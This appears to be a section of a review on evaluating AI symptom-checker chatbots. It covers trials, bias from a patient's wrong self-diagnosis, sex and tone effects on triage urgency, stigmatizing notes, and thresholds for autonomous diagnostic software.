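Simulated participants would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients' choices of care were either all right or all wrong, whereas real people's choices varied. The simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human ones. A developer can use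 simulated patients to find obvious faults cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for a trial with people.

### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Newer models would probably do better alone, but their users would not necessarily do better, since much of the loss in the trial came after the model had given a relevant answer.

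*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with people who had real symptoms. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of the chatbot. The basic version's only instruction was to keep to health topics, so the user led the conversation. Two others asked standard medical-history questions, and two chose their own questions over several turns. The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its top five diagnoses included the right one.

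The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic one. Versions that asked standard questions scored 77.5% and those that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues attribute the gap in the Bean trial largely to what users left out. Their results support asking more questions, but more of that gap arose after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

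This study provides little evidence about false reassurance because it measured diagnosis rather than urgency and had no group without AI. The main accuracy figures come from the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Anyone who felt reassured and stayed at home would be missing from that group. Breda and colleagues asked about diagnoses both at the start and two weeks later, so some participants may have already known their diagnosis when they described their symptoms.

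A trial in China comes closer to repeating the Bean design. According to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants read one of 48 short cases, guessed the illness, and then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. A registry summary, AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The first guess is a useful addition because it can show whether the tool changed a person's mind for better or worse.

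Google has also tried its diagnostic chatbot AMIE with 100 clinic patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and that a physician supervised every conversation. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the study can't show how often AMIE would miss an emergency.

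Asking more questions is a drawback if it makes people give up before they get the advice. Interviews in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) suggest that people value a chatbot that asks for context first, even when this delays the answer by several turns. But an observational study of Symptomate, a public symptom checker, found that only 54% of those who started its chatbot finished, compared with 73% for its questionnaire. The chatbot took about twice as long. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) left the unfinished sessions out of its analysis, as many evaluations do. A safety test should count them, because someone who gives up halfway may have an emergency.

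### Patients who have already decided what is wrong

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what happens when a patient arrives with a wrong diagnosis in mind. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the ordinary version, it described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, it adopted the most plausible wrong answer, emphasised whatever supported that answer and played down the rest, but still included the contrary facts.

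Each model exchanged three rounds of messages with the simulated patient and then chose one of the four answers. Zuo and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the final choice. OpenAI designed o1-mini to reason through a problem before answering.

| Model that talked to the patient | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
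|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

The patient's belief lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up no better than guessing. When the six models were wrong, they chose the patient's favoured answer 47% to 81% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random.

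Changing the instructions helped only a little. The best instruction, to consider all relevant medical aspects before responding, raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias helped some and hurt others. An instruction to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six models worse. Making the models' output less random didn't help, and it lowered the accuracy of the weaker models further.

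The second model, o1-mini, appears to have been a much better remedy, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that it restored most of the lost accuracy. But o1-mini was also better at the exam questions, and it raised scores with ordinary patients by 3 to 17 points. A fairer measure of resistance to bias is the gap between the two-model system's accuracy with ordinary patients and with biased ones, which was still 5.5 to 14.8 points. For GPT-4o, adding o1-mini widened the gap from 8.5 points to 12.4.

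When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, its score fell only 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. These results support using a strong reasoning model from the start rather than adding one at the end, when the first model may already have encouraged the patient's mistake. Zuo and colleagues prefer the two-model design because reasoning models cost more and may converse less fluently, but they did not measure fluency.

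The size of the effect in real consultations is unknown. The simulated patients used medical terms and never doubted their diagnosis, and the Bean trial shows how poorly simulated patients can represent real ones. The wrong diagnosis could also be more serious than the right one, so the study measured how easily a patient can sway the models, not how often the models give false reassurance. All the models tested are old, but newer ones can still be swayed, as Claude Opus 4.6 was by reassuring remarks in the vignette tests.

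### One million consultations

In an invented example, a tool handles a million consultations, 1% of them emergencies, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The tool could look very safe, yet it would miss 500 of the 10,000 emergencies.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises emergency care | 9,500 | 198,000 | 207,500 |
| Tool gives the all-clear | 500 | 792,000 | 792,500 |
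| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tool misses 500 emergencies and raises 198,000 false alarms. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that 99.94% of the tool's all-clears are correct (792,000 of 792,500).

The advertised figure is high mainly because emergencies are rare, and it barely changes when the tool misses more of them. If the sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, the tool would miss 5,000 emergencies instead of 500, but the share of its all-clears that were correct would fall by just over half a percentage point, to 99.37%.

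The 99.94% is also an average across all users, so an all-clear is more likely to be right for someone with a runny nose than for someone with chest pain. If 10% of the people who report chest pain have an emergency, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, about 1 in 145 of its all-clears to them will be wrong, compared with 1 in 1,585 overall.

A developer can reduce the misses by lowering the threshold, so that the tool advises emergency care on weaker evidence. If this raises sensitivity to 99% and lowers specificity to 60%, the tool misses 100 emergencies instead of 500, but it raises 396,000 false alarms. Each additional emergency it catches comes with 495 more false alarms.

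Some of those people will pay for a visit they didn't need, and others will fill emergency departments and make patients with real emergencies wait longer. Chatbots may already overstate urgency in some areas. In one of the tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but gave the right level of urgency for only 2 of the 28 cases in the second-lowest category.

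Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore the tool. If one in five of the 9,500 people correctly warned of an emergency ignored the warning, 1,900 would go without emergency care, nearly four times the number the original tool missed. A test that checks only the tool's answers would count all 9,500 as successes.

### Do people follow the advice?

The Symptomate study gives some idea of how people respond to such warnings. Marecka and colleagues, who work for the tool's maker, Infermedica, analysed 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. Users chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, which both used the same medical software to determine how urgent each case was. Afterwards, they could answer a survey about what they intended to do.

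| Advice | Intended to follow it, chatbot | Intended to follow it, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Go to the emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

People were far more willing to accept reassurance than a warning. If they behave as they say they will, they are much more likely to follow mistaken reassurance than a correct warning. But many of the warnings may have been false alarms, and some people who didn't plan to go to the emergency room may have intended to see a doctor elsewhere.

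The chatbot's higher figures don't prove that conversation persuades people. Users picked their own version, and only 31% of chatbot users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey. Those who answered may have been the ones who trusted the tool most.

The results are also weak evidence that tools prompt people to seek care they need. Of the 723 surveyed chatbot users whom the tool had directed to the emergency room, 171 said they would go. Some had presumably already planned to. The survey recorded only intentions, so it doesn't show how many went or needed to go.

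To measure a tool's effect, a tester should ask people what they plan to do before they use it, ask again afterwards, and then check what they did. Marecka and colleagues cite two services that compared people's plans with the tool's advice, one in an Australian health system and one at a Portuguese insurer. In both, the tool advised about half of the people who had planned an emergency visit to seek less urgent care. That saves money if the advice is right, but these are also the cases where false reassurance would do the most harm. A tester also needs to know how many people with a serious illness had planned to stay at home but sought care because of the tool. OpenAI's account of the woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost her vision describes such a case, but a success story chosen by the company can't show how common these cases are.

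### Evidence that reassurance delays care

Chatbots sometimes give dangerously reassuring advice, and some people skip medical visits because of what AI tells them. It is much harder to show that both have happened to the same seriously ill person. GPT-4o told one person to lie down in a dark room, but that person was a trial participant following a script, so the advice delayed nobody's care. Some people told Raynes and Maese that they had skipped a real visit, but they may not have needed it.

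The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar gap in a study by Zada and others, who gave ChatGPT incomplete questions like those people ask when trying to diagnose themselves. Evaluators judged only 31% of 94 answers correct, but the study did not measure whether patients were misdiagnosed or treated late.

Studies of real patients are scarce even for older tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, and all the tools in them followed fixed rules. The largest study, of a Dutch app, recruited 4,456 people but could compare the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

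A report about one patient can show that this kind of harm happens, though not how often. To judge it, a reader needs the saved conversation, including what the patient typed, and medical records showing that the illness was probably already present. These can show that the tool gave bad advice to someone who needed care. Showing that the advice caused the delay takes more evidence, such as a message in which the patient cancels a planned trip to hospital because of the reply. Without such evidence, the causal claim is unproven, because people also put off seeking care without consulting any software. Hospitals rarely record what a patient read before coming in, so most cases would leave no such evidence.

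## Testing whether a tool discounts what patients report

A patient can describe a symptom fully and still get less urgent advice because of their sex, the way they write, or something a doctor once wrote about them. To measure this dismissal, a tester keeps the clinical facts of a case fixed, changes a detail that doesn't affect its urgency, and checks whether the advice becomes less urgent.

### Comparing paired cases

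The tester writes two versions of each case, such as a calm message and an anxious one about the same chest pain, and gives them to the tool in separate conversations. Suppose the advice differs in 30 of 200 pairs, and the anxious patient gets the less urgent advice in 24 of those 30. If tone made no difference, the 30 would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would arise by chance only about once in 700 tests. A 15–15 split would show that the tool is inconsistent, but not that it dismisses anxious patients. ChatGPT Health's response to a friend's reassurance was closer to an even split.

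Language models also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester has to repeat prompts to measure how often this happens, a rate known as the noise floor. Without that baseline, a tester could easily mistake random variation for bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared pairs of answers to identical prompts and found that one model, Ministral 3 14B, gave different pain ratings in 35% of the pairs.

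Tests that use names to suggest a patient's race or sex need several names for each group, because one name can skew the result. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two white male names. It rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than his on a ten-point scale, and only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other white male name.

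As in other vignette tests, rewording can change the urgency by accident, so different doctors should judge each version.

### Why diagnosis and urgency need separate tests

Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a tool may have good reason to suggest different diagnoses to a man and a woman with the same symptoms. A difference in how urgently it tells them to seek care needs a separate justification. Suppose that, among patients with the same symptoms, the cause is condition A in 50% of women and 10% of men, condition B in 10% of women and 50% of men, and something minor in the rest. If A and B both need same-day care, 60% of each sex need it, and the advice should be the same even though the most likely diagnosis differs. If only B needs same-day care, 10% of the women and 50% of the men need it, which may justify different advice.

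In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not have affected the initial diagnosis. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times each for the male and female versions of every case. The male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model.

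Some of this is probably noise. The lists overlapped less when the researchers increased the randomness of the models' output, and they did not compare one set of male lists with another to see how much the lists vary by chance. They also didn't ask how urgently the patient needed care, so their results can't show dismissal.

In another experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues removed the patient's sex and made the models guess it. All four models labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. The researchers argue that disease frequency can't explain this uniformity, since depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But a model that must give a one-word answer may choose the more likely sex every time, even when the odds are only 60 to 40. Most specialties also had only one case, since the 50 cases covered 44 specialties.

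### A less alarming diagnosis for young women

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) did test urgency. The test patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong varied only the patient's stated age and sex, and ran each of the seven versions 30 times on each of three models, for 630 trials. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

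| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to diagnostic substitution, in which a model assigns a diagnosis associated with young women and then lowers the urgency to match. The diagnosis here is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), raised pressure in the skull without a tumour or other identified cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age, which would explain why the gap disappears at 65. But IIH can cause permanent vision loss, so Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whichever diagnosis is right.

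The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Gemini named IIH for every woman aged 25 or 38, but also for 77% of men aged 25. Claude named it for all men and women aged 25. It also mentioned a possible mass in 97% of its answers for the men, but Wong gives no matching figure for the women. At 38, Claude named IIH for 87% of women and still advised all of them to go to the emergency room. An IIH diagnosis therefore doesn't lower the urgency by itself, and the models may differ in how they arrive at their advice. A better test would specify the diagnosis in the prompt or ask for the urgency first.

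Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the case, so it's unclear whether the models under-triaged the women or over-triaged the men. The answers were also limited to three coarse options (the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care), and many of the women who got "appointment" were also told to seek urgent or prompt evaluation. The 30 runs show that the gap on this message is real, but they all repeat one case. A developer would need to test many other conditions that are more common in one sex.

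### Doubt and blame in a clinician's notes

A tool that reads medical records may also pick up a doctor's scepticism. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain without abnormal test results. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that expressed doubt, blamed the patient or insulted them. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" on his score.

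Nine models chose a treatment for each patient from four options, which the researchers scored 0, 50, 50 or 100 according to how much care each option offered. For fibromyalgia, the lowest option was only to remind the patient to follow their treatment, and the highest added a drug and the forms needed for adjustments at work. The researchers created 128 versions of each note with different names, ages and other personal details, for a total of about 69,000 decisions.

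All nine models tended to choose less care after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single phrase produced a statistically significant change, and more phrases produced larger ones. Doubt reduced care more than blame or insults did, and the effect was greatest for fibromyalgia. The wording of the notes mattered far more than the patient's race, sex or age.

Some substitutions changed the facts as well as the tone. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which describes heavier use of an opioid. The study also scored more care as better, although a patient with knee pain does not always need both a scan and a referral to a surgeon. And because the 128 versions of each note were nearly identical, the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. Still, the same pattern in nine models and four conditions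 is good evidence that slanted notes influence the choice of treatment. Huang and colleagues say that the models "exacerbate" human bias, but they tested no clinicians for comparison.

This also matters for automated labelling, because if a scribe or summarising tool copies a doctor's doubt into the next note, the next tool that processes the record will treat that doubt as part of the patient's history.

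### Patients' own words

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measured how much a patient's phrasing affects accuracy. A language model retold each of 1,000 exam questions in three ways. One version kept the clinical style, another described the illness through worries about money and work, and the third used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A second model checked that each retelling kept every original fact, and three physicians who reviewed 300 retellings found no facts missing or altered.

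Twelve open-weight models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical style, 54.6% in the version about money and work, and 53.1% in the third version. All twelve did worse with both patient voices, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0).

One patient had frontotemporal dementia and no hallucinations. In the third version, he says he does "not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most models chose the right answer from the clinical version, but when given his own account, most chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for causing visual hallucinations.

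The patient's voice may explain only part of the 9.6-point loss. The patient versions were more than twice as long, usually added medically relevant details and often left out the exact age. Singh and colleagues also generated them with a more random setting. On the 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, the loss was 6.5 points. Missing facts can't be the only cause, because the loss was still 6.8 points in 84 retellings about money and work that happened to include the original question word for word at the end.

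This loss of accuracy is not necessarily dismissal, because a wrong diagnosis may be more serious than the right one. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

### Tone and typing errors

Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 MIT study which found that typing errors, colourful language and gender cues changed models' triage recommendations. The Financial Times article *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* reported that models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 recommended much less care for female patients and suggested that some treat themselves at home. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) then compared models with clinicians and found that gender and writing style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'.

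*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, complicates the claim that models play symptoms down. It draws on 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 responses from five models. For each case, the physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. The reference standard was the majority view of three physicians on the original wording.

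GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more than the physicians. Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the patient's account in a more emotional or colloquial style. But even on the original cases, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse, so many of the new errors were over-triage, the opposite of dismissal. The pattern varied, and Qwen2.5-32B withheld needed care more often after some changes.

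Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same, to check that the rewording had not changed the medical facts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still lost about 3.5 points on average, and two other models lost 13 to 14. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but that was almost guaranteed because the team had selected cases in which the physicians were consistent. The models' losses still show that a change of tone or gender can alter a model's advice when most doctors would give the same advice as before.

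### Needs left out of women's care summaries

Social workers use case notes to decide what help an older person needs, and some councils now use language models to summarise the notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested such summaries at the London School of Economics, using records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a male and a female version of each record, excluding any that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

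Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, although the records were otherwise the same. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Two models from 2019 showed some differences.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary, interprets Gemma's summaries as diagnostic overshadowing, in which physical complaints are treated as emotional ones. In one case it describes, the man's summary kept his cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the woman's referred to emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Diagnostic overshadowing fits this case but not the overall results, because Gemma also wrote more about men's mental health than women's. A general tendency to understate women's needs fits those results better.

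Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer women less help after reading these summaries. Both newer models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current products. But Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results, so a buyer can't assume one model's result applies to another.

### Tests of pain treatment that found no difference

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases. They gave each patient one of four races and a sex, stating these directly in some prompts and suggesting them with a name in others. They compared each group with white men. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

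The results are strong evidence against large differences in pain ratings. In the main set of 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point out of ten. The opioid results were less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. Under a less strict correction, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients.

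The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Other tests have found differences. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. They also cite a study by Bellibatlu and others in which six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their decisions when nothing had changed. The two studies used different tasks, but the overlap suggests that noise could explain some of the audit's lower figures. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports gender bias in 15 of 16 studies, but this is weak evidence about medical advice because some of those studies looked at other tasks, such as writing recommendation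 letters.

The null results are compatible with Wong's findings. In most of the pain cases the cause was already clear, whereas Wong's headache case left the diagnosis open, so the patient's sex could affect it. ChatGPT Health's advice also showed no significant effect of race or gender, but its test cases were not chosen to include conditions like IIH. A tool that passes a general test for race and sex bias could still fail on a condition that doctors associate with one sex, or when its input includes a sceptical note.

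### Whether dismissal by software is an injustice

When someone is not believed because of prejudice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it epistemic injustice, "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue that ill people often suffer it, because others stereotype them as too emotional or confused to describe their own condition. Giorgia Pozzi extends the argument to software, using the example of NarxCare, an American system that gives patients a risk score for prescription drugs such as opioids. She argues that such a score can crowd out what patients say about their own pain.

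Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, accepts that this can happen but argues that critics too often assume it. On Fricker's account, an injustice occurs only when prejudice causes someone to receive less credibility than they deserve. A clinician might side with a risk score over a patient because of automation bias, which is a fault but not a prejudice. Or the score might be more accurate than the patient on a narrow question, such as the risk of addiction, and then it would be reasonable to believe it. Hummel therefore asks for evidence of why someone discounted the patient's account, and of how the software's accuracy compares with that of the judgement it replaces. He adds that even a real injustice has to be weighed against other considerations, such as the benefits of better care.

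He agrees with Pozzi about NarxCare itself. Independent evidence for the score is thin, and in one study, patients wrongly flagged by a related measure were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. His agreement seems to conflict with his own standard, because it relies on evidence of inaccuracy and he doesn't show that prejudice caused the inaccuracy.

Hummel also recognises that asking for evidence can be unfair. Fibromyalgia doesn't show up on standard tests, so if only test results count, patients with the condition can never prove that someone was wrong to doubt them. The same difficulty limits his appeal to accuracy. Researchers can check a prediction of addiction against what happens later, but the main evidence of how much pain someone feels is what that person says.

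Paired cases provide part of the evidence on whether a tool discounts what patients report. If two notes give the same facts, but the tool offers less care when the note says that the patient "insists" on his pain score, the tool is not responding to better evidence. The test can't show that the software is prejudiced, though the person who wrote the note may have been. A developer has reason to fix the fault either way.

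### Which remedies work

Singh and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the loss of accuracy when patients speak in their own words. The table gives averages for the 11 models that could follow all the instructions.

| Method | Correct, clinical style | Correct, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
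| Ignore style and reason step by step | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Read the fixed form and the patient's account | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

A tester who reports only the gap between the patient and clinical versions can count a change as a success when it made the answers worse. Telling a model to ignore the patient's style barely improved its answers to the patient versions, and the gap narrowed slightly because the model got worse at the clinical ones. Extracting facts into a fixed form halved the gap but made the answers to both versions worse, because the form had no field for useful information such as home remedies or exposures.

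Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical case worked better, but some rewrites included details the patient had not given. About a third included an invented exact age, typically off by eight years, and 19% to 29%, depending on the voice, included an invented vital sign, test result or dose.

Rewriting was less useful for stigmatizing notes. Huang and colleagues told models to rewrite the notes neutrally before choosing a treatment, which helped less than having them reason for longer, and neither method removed the effect. Models often fail to remove "noncompliant", perhaps because it already looks like a clinical term, whereas a patient's metaphor is easy to recognise as informal language.

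Follow-up questions could help when a model lacks information. Wong suggests that asking about weight or medicines might reduce the gap between men and women, but nobody has tested this on his case. The answers could also make IIH seem more likely, which would lower the urgency further. He mainly proposes judging urgency from the symptoms, separately from the likely diagnosis. A developer could do this with a written rule that sends anyone with a persistent headache and worsening vision for urgent assessment, whatever diagnosis the model ranks first.

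Keeping the patient's own words in the record lets a clinician check what a rewrite or summary has changed, though it doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. Singh and colleagues say that a rewrite must never replace the original account. A record should include whole statements, because isolated quotations can express doubt. One of the stigmatizing notes put quotation marks around "trouble" when describing why a patient could not get to the pharmacy.

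A patient's pain score is also worth recording. In a pilot for the pain audit, Young and Matthews included each patient's own rating, and two of the four models copied it exactly every time. The researchers removed the ratings from later prompts because copying would hide any bias in a model's own assessment. In ordinary use, a model that copies the patient's score at least doesn't lower it, though it may still recommend too little treatment.

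## Deciding whether a tool may act without a clinician

Health authorities already accept some diagnostic software that works without a clinician's review, almost always for one narrow task. Those tools are a useful guide to the evidence a symptom chatbot would need before anyone could rely on it in the same way.

### Degrees of oversight

| Who checks | Example | Results that reach a patient unreviewed |
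|---|---|---|
| A clinician decides with the tool's help | A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas | None |
| A clinician approves each output | A doctor signs off a renewal before the pharmacy receives it | None |
| A clinician sees only flagged cases | Software reports normal chest X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist | Everything the software considers normal |
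| A clinician audits samples | A doctor checks 5–10% of each month's renewals afterwards | All of them, though a doctor later sees a few |
| Nobody | Someone asks a chatbot about chest pain | All of them |

A clinician who reviews a tool's output may still miss an error. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 59% of those recommendations. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

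Clinicians can review some of a tool's results and not others. If eye-screening software wrongly reports disease, a specialist will examine the patient and find the mistake, but if it wrongly reports a healthy eye, nobody looks again until the next screening. In most of these tools, the unreviewed result is the one that reports no problem, so safety depends mainly on sensitivity. A clinician who checks only flagged cases can correct false alarms but will not see an emergency the software failed to flag.

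### Four tasks that software can do alone

| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity | If the image is unsuitable | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | 87% | 91% | Retake it, then refer to an eye specialist | Eye specialist |
| Tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray | 90–92% | 23–66% | Retake it or ask a human reader | Laboratory test, usually of sputum |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | 99% | 28% | Radiologist reads it | Radiologist reads it |
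| Clearing harmless skin lesions | about 96% | about 65% | Dermatologist assesses the lesion | Dermatologist reviews the case |

The eye figures come from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. The reference standard was stricter than the test, because a specialist reading centre graded wider photographs and scans of the retina. The FDA has since cleared other autonomous eye-screening products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

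IDx-DR missed about one in eight people who had more than mild diabetic eye disease. This miss rate is easier to accept than it would be for heart attacks, because the disease usually develops slowly and every negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months. The repeat test offers some protection, but less than an independent test would, because whatever hid the disease the first time may still be there. The manufacturer also excludes people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need an eye specialist regardless of the software's result.

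The software graded 96% of participants' images, in some cases only after staff had used drops to widen the pupils. Ordinary clinics may do worse. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Google eye-screening system in Thailand rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Some clinics had poor lighting. Referring everyone with an unreadable image prevents the software from guessing, but it sends people with healthy eyes on long trips to a specialist.

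In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink, a tool certified in Europe since 2022, on chest X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including all but one of the 617 with critical findings. The tradeoff for that sensitivity was that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists from writing about 8% of their chest X-ray reports.

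The number of normal X-rays a tool can clear depends on how many misses a hospital will tolerate. When Plesner and colleagues tested another product in 2024, it cleared 24.5% of normal X-rays at a sensitivity of 99.9%, and 52.7% at a sensitivity of 98%. So a hospital could clear about twice as many normal X-rays by accepting up to 20 times as many misses.

In England, the skin tool DERM assesses lesions that a GP has already referred as possible cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM either clears it or passes it to a dermatologist. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technology, estimated DERM's accuracy in 2025 and recommended its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. If 60 of 1,000 referred lesions were cancer, DERM would clear about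 611 of the 940 harmless ones and two or three of the cancers. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that DERM has cleared, so to find those missed cancers a hospital would have to follow the cleared patients, for example by checking later cancer registrations.

### Choosing a threshold for tuberculosis

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that tuberculosis programmes may use software in place of a human reader for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. The three products that WHO reviewed performed about as well as human readers.

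The software gives each X-ray a score, often from 0 to 100, and the programme decides which score is high enough for a laboratory test. The score is not the probability of tuberculosis, and a score of 50 can mean different things in different products or versions. *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (2021), by Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, compared five products on 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five did worse in older people and in those who had had tuberculosis before. At a sensitivity of 90%, only two reached a specificity of 70%, WHO's minimum target for such a test.

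A programme therefore needs local data. It takes a sample of the people it plans to screen and gives everyone both an X-ray and the laboratory test, including those with low scores, since some of them will be missed cases. It can then calculate the effect of each possible threshold. For *N* people with prevalence *p*:

missed cases = *N* × *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

laboratory tests = *N* × *p* × sensitivity + *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

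The table uses invented figures for 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | Laboratory tests | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 50% | 5 | 5,045 | 53 |
| 50 | 90% | 70% | 10 | 3,060 | 34 |
| 70 | 75% | 90% | 25 | 1,065 | 14 |
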